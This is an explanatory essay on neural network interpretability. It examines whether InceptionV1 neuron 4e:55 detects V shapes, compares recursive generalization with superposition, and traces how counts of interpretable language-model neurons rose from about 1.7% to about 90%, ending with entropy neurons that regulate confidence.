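Let v be 1 when an image contains a suitable V, let o be 1 when the image shows a cat or a car, and let each be 0 otherwise. In their simplest forms, the three descriptions are o, v and (v + o)/2, and they predict the following activations.

| Test image | List of objects: o | V only: v | Both count: (v + o)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face or car front with a V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
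| Bare V with no object | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cat or car without a V | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top examples that made the neuron famous belong in the first row, where all three descriptions agree, so more pictures of that kind can't distinguish between them. The pool table nearly fits the second row and is evidence against a plain list, but we can't use it to choose between the other two descriptions without comparing the neuron's activation on the pool table with its activation on a cat.

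Bare V shapes would be easy to draw, so a researcher could vary the angle between the arms, rotate the figure and plot the neuron's response, as researchers did for curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. This would also make the hypothesis more exact, because "V" doesn't yet specify which way the point should face or how wide the V can be.

For the third row, a researcher could use cats curled up or seen from behind and cars seen from the side, or take a photograph that activates the neuron and stretch the narrow end until the taper disappears. Cat legs need the same test. Two legs that meet at the body might form an upside-down V, but the Hindustan Times, IBTimes UK and Head Topics don't list legs among the triggers, although legs made up a third of the original description.

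A researcher could use the incoming weights to test the V-shape reading without judging shapes by eye. An earlier neuron i with weight wᵢ and activation aᵢ(x) contributes wᵢaᵢ(x) to the sum for image x. The researcher could average these contributions over many cats and over many cars, then compare the two lists. If the neuron detects a V, many of the same earlier neurons should supply the activation in both cases, and switching them off should weaken both responses. If it responds to a mixture of cat and car features, the activation should come from neurons for fur and whiskers in cats and from neurons for windscreens and metal in cars, so switching off one group would leave the other response largely intact.

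The last test concerns how later layers use the neuron's output. Cammarata emphasizes this question, and Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a passage in which he explains that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks more about what each one lets through and keeps out. If later layers use 4e:55 as a sign of a tapering shape, switching it off should hurt the network's recognition of foxes, bullet trains and pool tables as well as cats and cars. ImageNet already has labelled photographs of all of these. If the neuron carries both a cat feature and a car feature, later layers should combine its output with that of other neurons to distinguish cats from cars, and switching it off should have little effect on pool tables.

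The Hindustan Times, IBTimes UK and Head Topics report only evidence from images that raise or lower the neuron's activation. None of them mentions results for bare V shapes, cats and cars without a V, shared incoming weights, or use by later layers. The reported evidence covers one or two of the seven kinds that Olah and colleagues had listed for curve detectors.

Cammarata and four coauthors have since run stricter tests on other neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) checked whether a written description could predict when a neuron would fire, and whether a model could use the description to write new inputs that activate the neuron strongly. They studied a language model, so their results don't bear on 4e:55. They also accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

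### Objections to the V reading

The description "V" may be loose enough to fit almost anything, since photographs are full of corners and a person looking for a V can usually find one. The reports also describe the shape differently. Head Topics calls it a V, the Hindustan Times refers to pointy objects, and one reader quoted by thezvi compares it to the spiky shape people tend to match with the made-up word "kiki". These descriptions lead to different predictions, since a cactus is spiky all over but has no single V.

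Although the V fits the neuron's response to a pool table and its lack of response to a snail's shell better than the old list does, a description that people can apply only after seeing the activation hasn't yet predicted anything. The dobermann illustrates this difficulty. Dobermanns have long, narrow muzzles and often upright ears, and someone asked in advance might well have guessed that the face would activate a V detector.

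The response to rounded shapes is weaker evidence for a V-shape detector than it seems, because InceptionV1 learned to choose among labels. A neuron that favours cats may have negative weights from features of snails and dogs just because those features count against a cat. Inhibition by round things in general, including plain circles, would be harder to explain this way.

The opposition between pointed and round would also be unusual for the network. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) compares the images that most excite randomly chosen units in InceptionV1 with those that most inhibit them. The two sets of images seem related in early layers but arbitrarily paired in later ones. Either 4e:55 is an exception, or some of those later pairs also have a connection that nobody has spotted. Calling the pairs arbitrary is the same kind of judgement that Olah and colleagues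 made about cats and cars, and it could turn out to be wrong for the same reason.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they name cells in animal brains. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang says the label "cat neuron" is tempting but may be a trap, because people choose the test images and interpret them by their own visual intuitions. Wang's warning supports Cammarata's complaint about nouns, but it applies equally to a person who looks at a grid of images and sees a V.

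*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a blunter objection from Chris Potts of Stanford University, that the essay is little more than a hunch. This seems about right for 4e:55, if "hunch" means a hypothesis worth testing. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. But the old reading was no better tested, since it rested on many of the same pictures and on one circuit involving other neurons.

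### Growth by offshoots

The V shape explains one neuron, but Cammarata also has a general theory of why neurons acquire several triggers, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to related things, and can then start to respond to things related to those. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he gives the example of a language neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on.

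IBTimes UK presents the V shape as an example of this process, but the V reading is a different kind of explanation from a chain of offshoots. Every input that fits the V reading contains a V, so one short description covers them all. The members of a chain may have no property in common. For example, "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through "diy", so an accurate description has to list the steps. Even if we understand how such a neuron developed, there may be no short description of what activates it.

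Recursive generalization and superposition predict different things about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron because they rarely appear together, whether or not they are alike, so a network retrained from a different random start could just as well pair cats with teapots. Under recursive generalization, the paired features should be alike in some way that the network's earlier layers can detect, so similar pairings should recur in other training runs.

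The two theories also predict different changes during training. If Cammarata's theory of recursive generalization is right, copies of a network saved at different stages should show a neuron's responses spreading outwards from its first trigger. Under superposition, an unrelated trigger could appear without any step in between. In networks with fewer neurons, superposition predicts more mixing of unrelated triggers, while recursive generalization predicts broader categories.

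Cammarata offers some evidence on how such neurons develop during training. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which again produced messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory". But "adjacent" is easy to see in hindsight. A more convincing test would be to list the offshoots a neuron is likely to grow when it is halfway through training, along with some unrelated triggers for comparison.

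Cammarata also rejects the original evidence for superposition. If the network had stored its car feature across a group of dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it, as the next layer does in the toy example of three features in two neurons. He reports that in InceptionV1 the car neuron's output reaches the dog neurons, but "nothing reads that combination" to recover the car. Olah and colleagues had shown that the car feature spreads across the dog neurons, but had argued only that the network could recover it.

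This is the essay's strongest point against the old account of the vision evidence, because it concerns the network's weights rather than how pictures look. It is still a claim that something doesn't exist, and a readout spread over several later neurons would be easy to miss. Cammarata adds that he never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of nobody who has published one. That leaves little direct evidence of superposition in InceptionV1, but doesn't rule it out.

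### A retrained InceptionV1

Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames problems in the old architecture, which he thinks kept the later layers from learning well and caused them to overflow. He also thinks weak tools made the results look worse than they were.

To test this, he trained the network with newer architectural improvements intended to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable. If that layer still has the original's 1,024 neurons, at most about ten remain hard to interpret.

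The unmodified architecture serves as a control. Its deep layers were still messy when Cammarata retrained it, so better tools and more sympathetic interpretation can't explain the whole difference. The comparison also weakens the case for superposition as the cause. Both versions were the same size and trained on the same photographs, so they had roughly the same useful features to represent and about as many neurons to represent them with. A shortage of neurons should therefore have been about as severe in both, but only one had the mixtures.

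However, a new architecture can change which features a network learns and which layer holds them, so fewer features may be competing for the last layer. The count also depends on what "easily interpretable" means. Many of the mixed neurons in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues would appear to respond to a single feature in their top examples, so a count based on strong activations could reach 99% in a network that still has some superposition.

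The last layer is also a favourable place to look for readable neurons. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and its last layer has slightly more neurons than that, so a well-trained network could give nearly every category its own neuron. Cammarata's other experiment partly addresses this concern, because he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. If size means the number of weights, and the layers shrink in proportion, the number of neurons per layer varies about 17-fold, since the weights between two layers grow with the product of their widths. Some of these networks would then have had too few neurons in the last layer to give each category its own, unless even the smallest was larger than the original.

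Cammarata found that smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single car neuron covering many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should instead combine rare, unrelated features. The comparison across network sizes is therefore better evidence for his theory than the 99% figure, if he judged the small networks as strictly as the large ones.

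None of this explains the neurons that first puzzled people. The retrained network has different weights, so understanding a neuron in its last layer doesn't tell us what any neuron in the old network does. In Cammarata's account, neuron 4e:55 had a short description all along, but people missed it because they were thinking in nouns. The account attributes the mess in the original last-layer neurons to the network having learned badly, so better observers would have found them messy too. Some of those neurons may have responded to a few related things that a patient person could list, and others may have no short description at all. Finding out would require studying the original weights, one neuron at a time.

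## Language-model neurons that automated descriptions failed to explain

A large language model has too many neurons for anyone to study each one closely, so researchers examined neurons briefly, or had another model do it, and reported the share they could explain. The best-known count, from 2023, was about 1.7%. In 2026, Cammarata put the share at about 70% for the same network and about 90% for a newer one. The older network's neurons had not changed, so most of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from changes in how people described them and what they accepted as an explanation.

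### Two minutes per neuron

Language-model neurons already had a bad reputation before anyone automated the work. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make them easier to read by changing the function each neuron applies to its summed input. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's sum by a share that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The shares add up to 1, and the largest sums get most of the total. Multiplying each neuron's sum by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If only one neuron has a large sum, its value barely changes, but a feature spread thinly over many neurons shrinks. This encourages the network to put each feature in one neuron.

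At each of five model sizes, some of the authors judged 60 random neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, usually reading 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The headline result, that about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, comes from the models of up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%.

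Elhage and colleagues expected annotators to miss some simple descriptions, but also to accept some wrong ones, because the passages rarely included cases where the supposed pattern appeared and the neuron didn't fire. They suspected that neurons in the largest model represented more sophisticated ideas, which take longer to recognise. Two annotators judged about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, but a third, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, judged only about 20% interpretable.

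After publication, the team grew more pessimistic about this measure because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. SoLU may make this worse, because the models needed an extra step to perform well. This step rescales the layer's activations and can restore the thinly spread features that SoLU had shrunk.

Elhage and colleagues said some uninterpretable neurons might represent "alien features", real features that people find hard to understand. They noted that features had sometimes seemed incomprehensible until somebody proposed the right hypothesis. But many neurons responded to several things that each made sense alone, and they thought the simpler explanation was that these neurons represented a mixture of features.

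### GPT-4 as the reader

A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the reading to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Having GPT-4 explain neurons was Cammarata's idea. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists three steps in their procedure:

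1. GPT-4 sees passages with the neuron's activation beside each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 gets the description and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation on every token. This is called simulation.
3. A program scores the description by how well the predicted activations match the real ones.

Correlation measures the match. It is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. The invented example below has two candidate descriptions of one neuron.

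| | The | Titanic | sailed | in | April | Correlation with real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Simulated from "the Titanic" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simulated from "proper nouns" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.53 |

The broader description loses because "April" is a proper noun and the neuron doesn't fire on it.

A neuron can score low because GPT-4 described it poorly, because GPT-4 misapplied a good description when simulating it, or because it has no good short description. The score alone can't distinguish these causes, but OpenAI's summary of the project gives reasons to think poor descriptions caused some of the failures. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron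 responded to them.

The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata describes the 1.7% figure, about 5,200 neurons, as the result of the team's "most generous measure". OpenAI also reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand, so the team did not take a low score as proof that a neuron was meaningless.

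Even the best descriptions were less reliable than their scores suggested. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all the text that fitted their descriptions and on no other text, and whether changing the neurons affected how the model handled the concepts described. The descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in still had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little effect on how the model handled those concepts.

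OpenAI also noted that its descriptions covered the text that activates a neuron but not the neuron's effect on the output, a limitation that became important in 2026. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences. Elhage and colleagues had already found a late-layer neuron that fires on the token "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model spell "nappies". This effect is hard to infer from the neuron's input alone, as are the effects of neurons that regulate the model's confidence.

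### Gates and poles

In GPT-2 XL, a neuron computes one weighted sum and passes it through a smooth relative of ReLU. Most newer language models use a gated neuron, often called a SwiGLU neuron, which computes two sums and multiplies them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the formula for a whole layer. For a single neuron that reads the vector h, it comes to

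g = w_gate · h and u = w_up · h

a = SiLU(g) × u

The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream. SiLU(g) is g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is close to g when g is large and positive and close to zero when g is very negative. The first sum therefore works as a gate, and the second sets the sign and part of the size of a.

| Gate sum g | Second sum u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
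| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, as in the first two rows, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, which researchers call its two poles. The positive pole adds a multiple of w_down and the negative pole subtracts one, so their direct effects on the model are opposite. They also respond to different text, since u has to be positive for one and negative for the other. A single description covering both poles could easily look like a mixture even if each pole has a simple description.

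A neuron in GPT-2 XL has only one pole worth describing, because its function never gives a value much below zero. (The word "activation" also varies between papers. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* uses it for SiLU(g) alone, which leaves out the sign of u and almost eliminates the negative pole.)

### Cammarata's new counts

In 2026, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. The Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have a single main meaning. With a sample of this size, chance could shift the figure by about four percentage points, far less than the gap between 70% and 1.7%.

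In his better-known estimate, for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata puts about 90% of poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% as having two related jobs. The other 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary, but reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata counts a neuron as having one job even if it also responds weakly to related subjects, which he treats as offshoots of the main job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

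An automated tool had also attributed some "unrelated jobs" to the Titanic neuron. Cammarata's team looked into them and found that the neuron was often firing where the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Cammarata writes that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related when his team examines them closely.

### Testing the new descriptions

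The essay's percentages are based on judgements about whether neurons make sense. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts.

The researchers first measured how much the weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

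Tigges and colleagues call this a modest effect. In the SoLU experiments, where total losses ran from 1.6 to 3, a difference of 0.01 in loss was equivalent to about a 5% difference in model size. At that rate, a 2.9% rise in loss is roughly what one would expect from a model a fifth to a third smaller. The conversion may not carry over well to a different model, but it suggests that the weak activations are useful together, even if each one matters little.

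Tigges and colleagues then asked how many roles a neuron has. For different texts, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons it affected, and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that had far more effect than the rest. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "tornado", which has a similar spelling but an unrelated meaning.

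To describe the neurons, the researchers used AI agents that could run experiments, and they tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but that is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. Near misses, such as passages about Utah, would better test whether a description is too broad.

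The second test was a stricter version of the simulation from 2023. A model predicted a neuron's strong activations from its description, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from switching the neuron off these predictions repaired. The score can be written as

(loss with neuron off − loss with simulated activations) / (largest reduction in loss that could be restored)

The average score was 73%. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible result would undo 0.008 of that. A score of 73% means the description undoes about 0.0058. This is a better measure than correlation because it weights errors by how much they harm the model's predictions, but it covers only the range in which the neuron fires strongly.

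In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description seems unlikely to make that possible, but an incomplete one could, because the model needs to know only one of a neuron's triggers to activate it.

A good describer might also find patterns in units that have no function in the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and coauthors, who found neurons in image models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. The 95% and 73% figures cover only neurons, so by themselves they don't show that neurons are better units than random directions.

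In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder latents, which researchers train specifically to be readable. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) notes that, for subject–verb agreement, circuits built from neurons were about as small and accurate as those built from latents.

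*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a layer's computation. When the researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations and separated positive from negative ones, the neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features. Many of those features were copies of individual neurons. The rest varied between training runs but included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented, so interpretable neurons may still leave out some of a layer's features.

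### One word for two unrelated facts

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model instead of what activates it. Each neuron has one output vector, w (w_down in the formula above), and can only add multiples of w, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector inside the model into the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

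The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It fires when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". Someone who looked only at its triggers would see hacking tools and the New Testament, and would probably call it polysemantic. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

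This neuron's gate is open only for negative activations, so the neuron adds −w, the direction that corresponds to "John". A researcher who interpreted w without checking the sign would be describing a direction that the neuron hardly ever adds.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against a strong form of superposition, in which a typical neuron's output would push several unrelated features at once. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. If the meaning had changed from layer to layer, a single reading of w would have been of little use.

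However, the 1% figure counts only cases in which two unrelated concepts appear together, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron whose positive pole adds one word and whose negative pole adds an unrelated one would not be counted. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that has no word.

The description "adds John" is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify when the neuron fires. If the neuron helps with every fact whose answer is John, it should fire when a prompt asks for Kennedy's first name. If it doesn't, the description is too broad, and the neuron may respond only to particular Johns, which a full description would have to list.

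Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used such readings of what activates a neuron and what it adds to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour by adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The readings are therefore accurate enough for these purposes, though a neuron can be useful even if its description is incomplete.

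### From 1.7% to 90%

thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The table shows how much the main counts differ.

| Count | Network | Unit | Describer | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | ordinary models, up to 40 layers | neuron | a person, for 1–2 minutes | one rule for 80% of the strongest activations | about 35% |
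| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | GPT-4 | simulated activations match real ones | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | Cammarata with modern AI tools | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | pole | Cammarata's team with modern AI tools | one main job, offshoots allowed | about 90% |

The second and third rows describe the same network, so a change of model can't explain any of the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The remaining 20 or so percentage points could come from Qwen3-32B being a different model, from counting poles instead of neurons, or from differences between Cammarata's two audits.

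Cammarata thinks modern networks are easier to read. But in 2023 OpenAI found that its method worked worse on larger models, and among SoLU models, the 64-layer ones were also the least readable. These observations may be compatible if larger networks have neurons for narrower things, as Cammarata believes. Each neuron may then have a simpler role but be harder to recognise for someone who doesn't know the subject or has only two minutes to study it.

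Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes the standard easier to meet. A gated neuron that responds to the Titanic at one pole and to tax law at the other would count as two successes, but might count as one failure if whole neurons were counted. If 90% of poles have one main function, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles, and many of those neurons would still have two functions. It is reasonable to treat poles separately because they have opposite effects, but the percentage should be compared only with other counts of poles.

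GPT-4 was worse than people at describing neurons in 2023, but today's models are much stronger. Better procedures also help. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had several AI agents break a neuron's activations into simple components, group these by meaning and revise each description after checking it against the neuron. The resulting descriptions correlated significantly better with the real activations than descriptions written in a single pass. The method also found more polysemanticity, because it uncovered meanings that single-pass descriptions had missed. Better descriptions can therefore explain more neurons while showing that fewer of them have only one meaning.

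The standard also changed, and figures from 2022 and 2023 suggest how much this can matter. People found a plausible reading for 35% of ordinary neurons in two minutes, but GPT-4's descriptions passed for only 1.7%, and the median neuron studied by Bricken and colleagues in 2023 scored 0 out of 14. The models differed, but all were ordinary ones from roughly the same period, and the figures are too far apart to be estimates of the same thing.

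A neuron can meet the "one main meaning" standard more easily than it can reach a high simulation score. Suppose that, in a text of 100 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on two mentions of the Titanic, 3 on 20 words about other ships, and 0 on the rest. The description "the Titanic" predicts 10 for the two mentions and 0 everywhere else. A person would accept this description because it gets every strong activation right, but its predictions have a correlation of only 0.74 with the real activations, below the 0.8 that just over 1,000 neurons reached in 2023.

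Cammarata's descriptions of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons could be scored with the 2023 simulation method. This would help show whether the old and new counts differ mainly because of who wrote the descriptions or how they were judged. If most scored well, that would show that GPT-4 had missed thousands of accurate descriptions, and that this was the main reason the old count was low. If most scored badly, the new count is high mainly because it includes descriptions that the old test would have rejected.

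### How many things count as one

Nanda objects to this standard, saying that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata concedes much of this, writing that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count together. He included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he somewhat opposes applying a single threshold to all neurons. He thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. If the extra triggers are related to the main one, researchers can study the network directly, whether they count such a neuron as one thing or three.

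In his closer examinations, about 97% of neurons with strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. Roughly 90% had one function and 7% had two related ones. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks superposition makes neurons hopeless to interpret. But without a fixed threshold, another team can't repeat the count to check it. "Related" is also at least as vague as "one thing". Cammarata's "iy" neuron has related triggers, but nobody who knew only its main function would predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

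Tigges and colleagues answer the objection differently. They agree that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept, so they group its activations by their role in the network and treat similarity of meaning as secondary. This bases the word "mode" on something other than the observer's intuitions, although somebody still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same mode. They claim a single or dominant mode only for a majority of neurons, which is more cautious than the essay's conclusion, and they tested a different model from the one behind the 90% figure. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, promises a labelling study of that figure.

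### Describing every neuron and explaining the model

Nanda also worries that explaining part of what a neuron does, even well, can't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The example is fanciful, but later layers do take input from many neurons at once, and a combination of neurons can carry information that separate descriptions of each one would miss.

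Researchers can partly address this by studying combinations of neurons. Tigges and colleagues trace the circuits around each neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge spread over many neurons can therefore still be interpretable.

The guarantee is harder to provide because a 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, which can hide a rare situation where the weak activations determine what the model does. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to predict harmful behaviour before anyone has seen it, including in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions that fit the texts researchers used may fail in those situations.

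inneratom-ai also found that the strong activations are less sparse than the headline figure suggests. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied has a shared expert that is always on, and they had left it untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A better way of choosing which neurons to keep reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

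The same team measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to stay within that 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, accurate descriptions of the neurons the largest model needs for a single token would total nearly three million words.

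## Units explained by their effect on the output: entropy neurons and dense latents

Shone and Dunlap could describe a neuron by the word it makes more likely, such as "John". Other units adjust the whole output rather than favouring a particular word, for example by making the model less sure of its prediction. Text on any subject can need such an adjustment, so the examples that activate a unit most may suggest no topic. Researchers have explained two groups of these units, entropy neurons and some dense latents, mainly by tracing their effects on later steps of the calculation.

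### Large weights that favour no word

A language model's output layer turns the residual stream into a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A neuron in the last layer can influence the prediction only through these final steps. One would expect a neuron with large output weights to strongly raise or lower the scores of some tokens.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, noticed neurons in GPT-2 Medium that don't fit this expectation. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active of 4,096 more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but when Katz and Belinkov projected the weights onto the vocabulary, the result was spread unusually evenly across it. They named them "regularization neurons" and suggested, without running interventions to check, that the neurons might add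 a sort of constant bias to the residual stream.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) came across such a neuron by another route in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Training penalises large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron which keeps large weights is probably useful. They looked at the neurons with the largest weights in a copy of GPT-2 Medium. Most were fairly uninteresting, firing only on the marker that opens a text. But the fifteenth largest, neuron 945 in the last layer, had a direct effect on the scores that varied less from word to word than that of any other neuron in the model.

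The variation matters because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For a word i with score sᵢ, the probability is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so its value doesn't change. A neuron that changes every word's score by about the same amount therefore has almost no direct effect on the output, however large its weights are.

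Neither group judged the neurons uninterpretable. Katz and Belinkov tentatively suggested a function for them, and Gurnee and colleagues called the low variation an "especially interesting property" and proposed an explanation in the same paper. The puzzle was why training would preserve such large weights if they seemed to do so little.

### How a neuron can lower confidence

Just before the output layer, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. (It also applies learned scaling, which doesn't affect the explanation.) Once the average is subtracted, the standard deviation is proportional to the length of the vector, so normalisation gives every residual stream the same length.

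Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and normalisation divides both by the vector's length. The output layer then computes the scores of three words as 4r₁, 2r₁ and 0, without using r₂. Now let a neuron add 1.73 to r₂.

| | Stream | Length | Normalised stream | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
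| Neuron on | (1, 1.73) | 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The neuron writes only to a direction that the output layer ignores, but it doubles the length of the stream. Normalisation then halves every component, including r₁, so all the scores shrink together. The words keep the same ranking, but the model is less confident in the top one. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

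This also explains the large weights. If the rest of the stream has length 1 and contains nothing in the ignored direction, a neuron has to add 0.48 in that direction to shrink the scores by just 10%.

A neuron can also have the opposite effect. If the stream already contains 1.73 in the ignored direction, a neuron that subtracts it brings the scores back from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron one layer earlier, with an output vector nearly opposite to that of neuron 945 (a cosine similarity of −0.886). They called neuron 945 an entropy neuron and the earlier one an anti-entropy neuron.

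GPT-2 Small's output layer turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so it could use all 768 directions of its input, but about a dozen hardly affect the scores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and measures how strongly each affects the result. The strength drops sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. The six entropy neurons they studied write almost exclusively to the directions after this drop.

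Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, helps create these directions. They compared two versions of the small model Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The weakest directions were even weaker in the version trained with dropout.

### Testing the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues tested their hypothesis by fixing neuron 945 at different activations and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 945's activation greatly increased both the divisor in the normalisation step and the output entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next word. The random neurons had no comparable effect.

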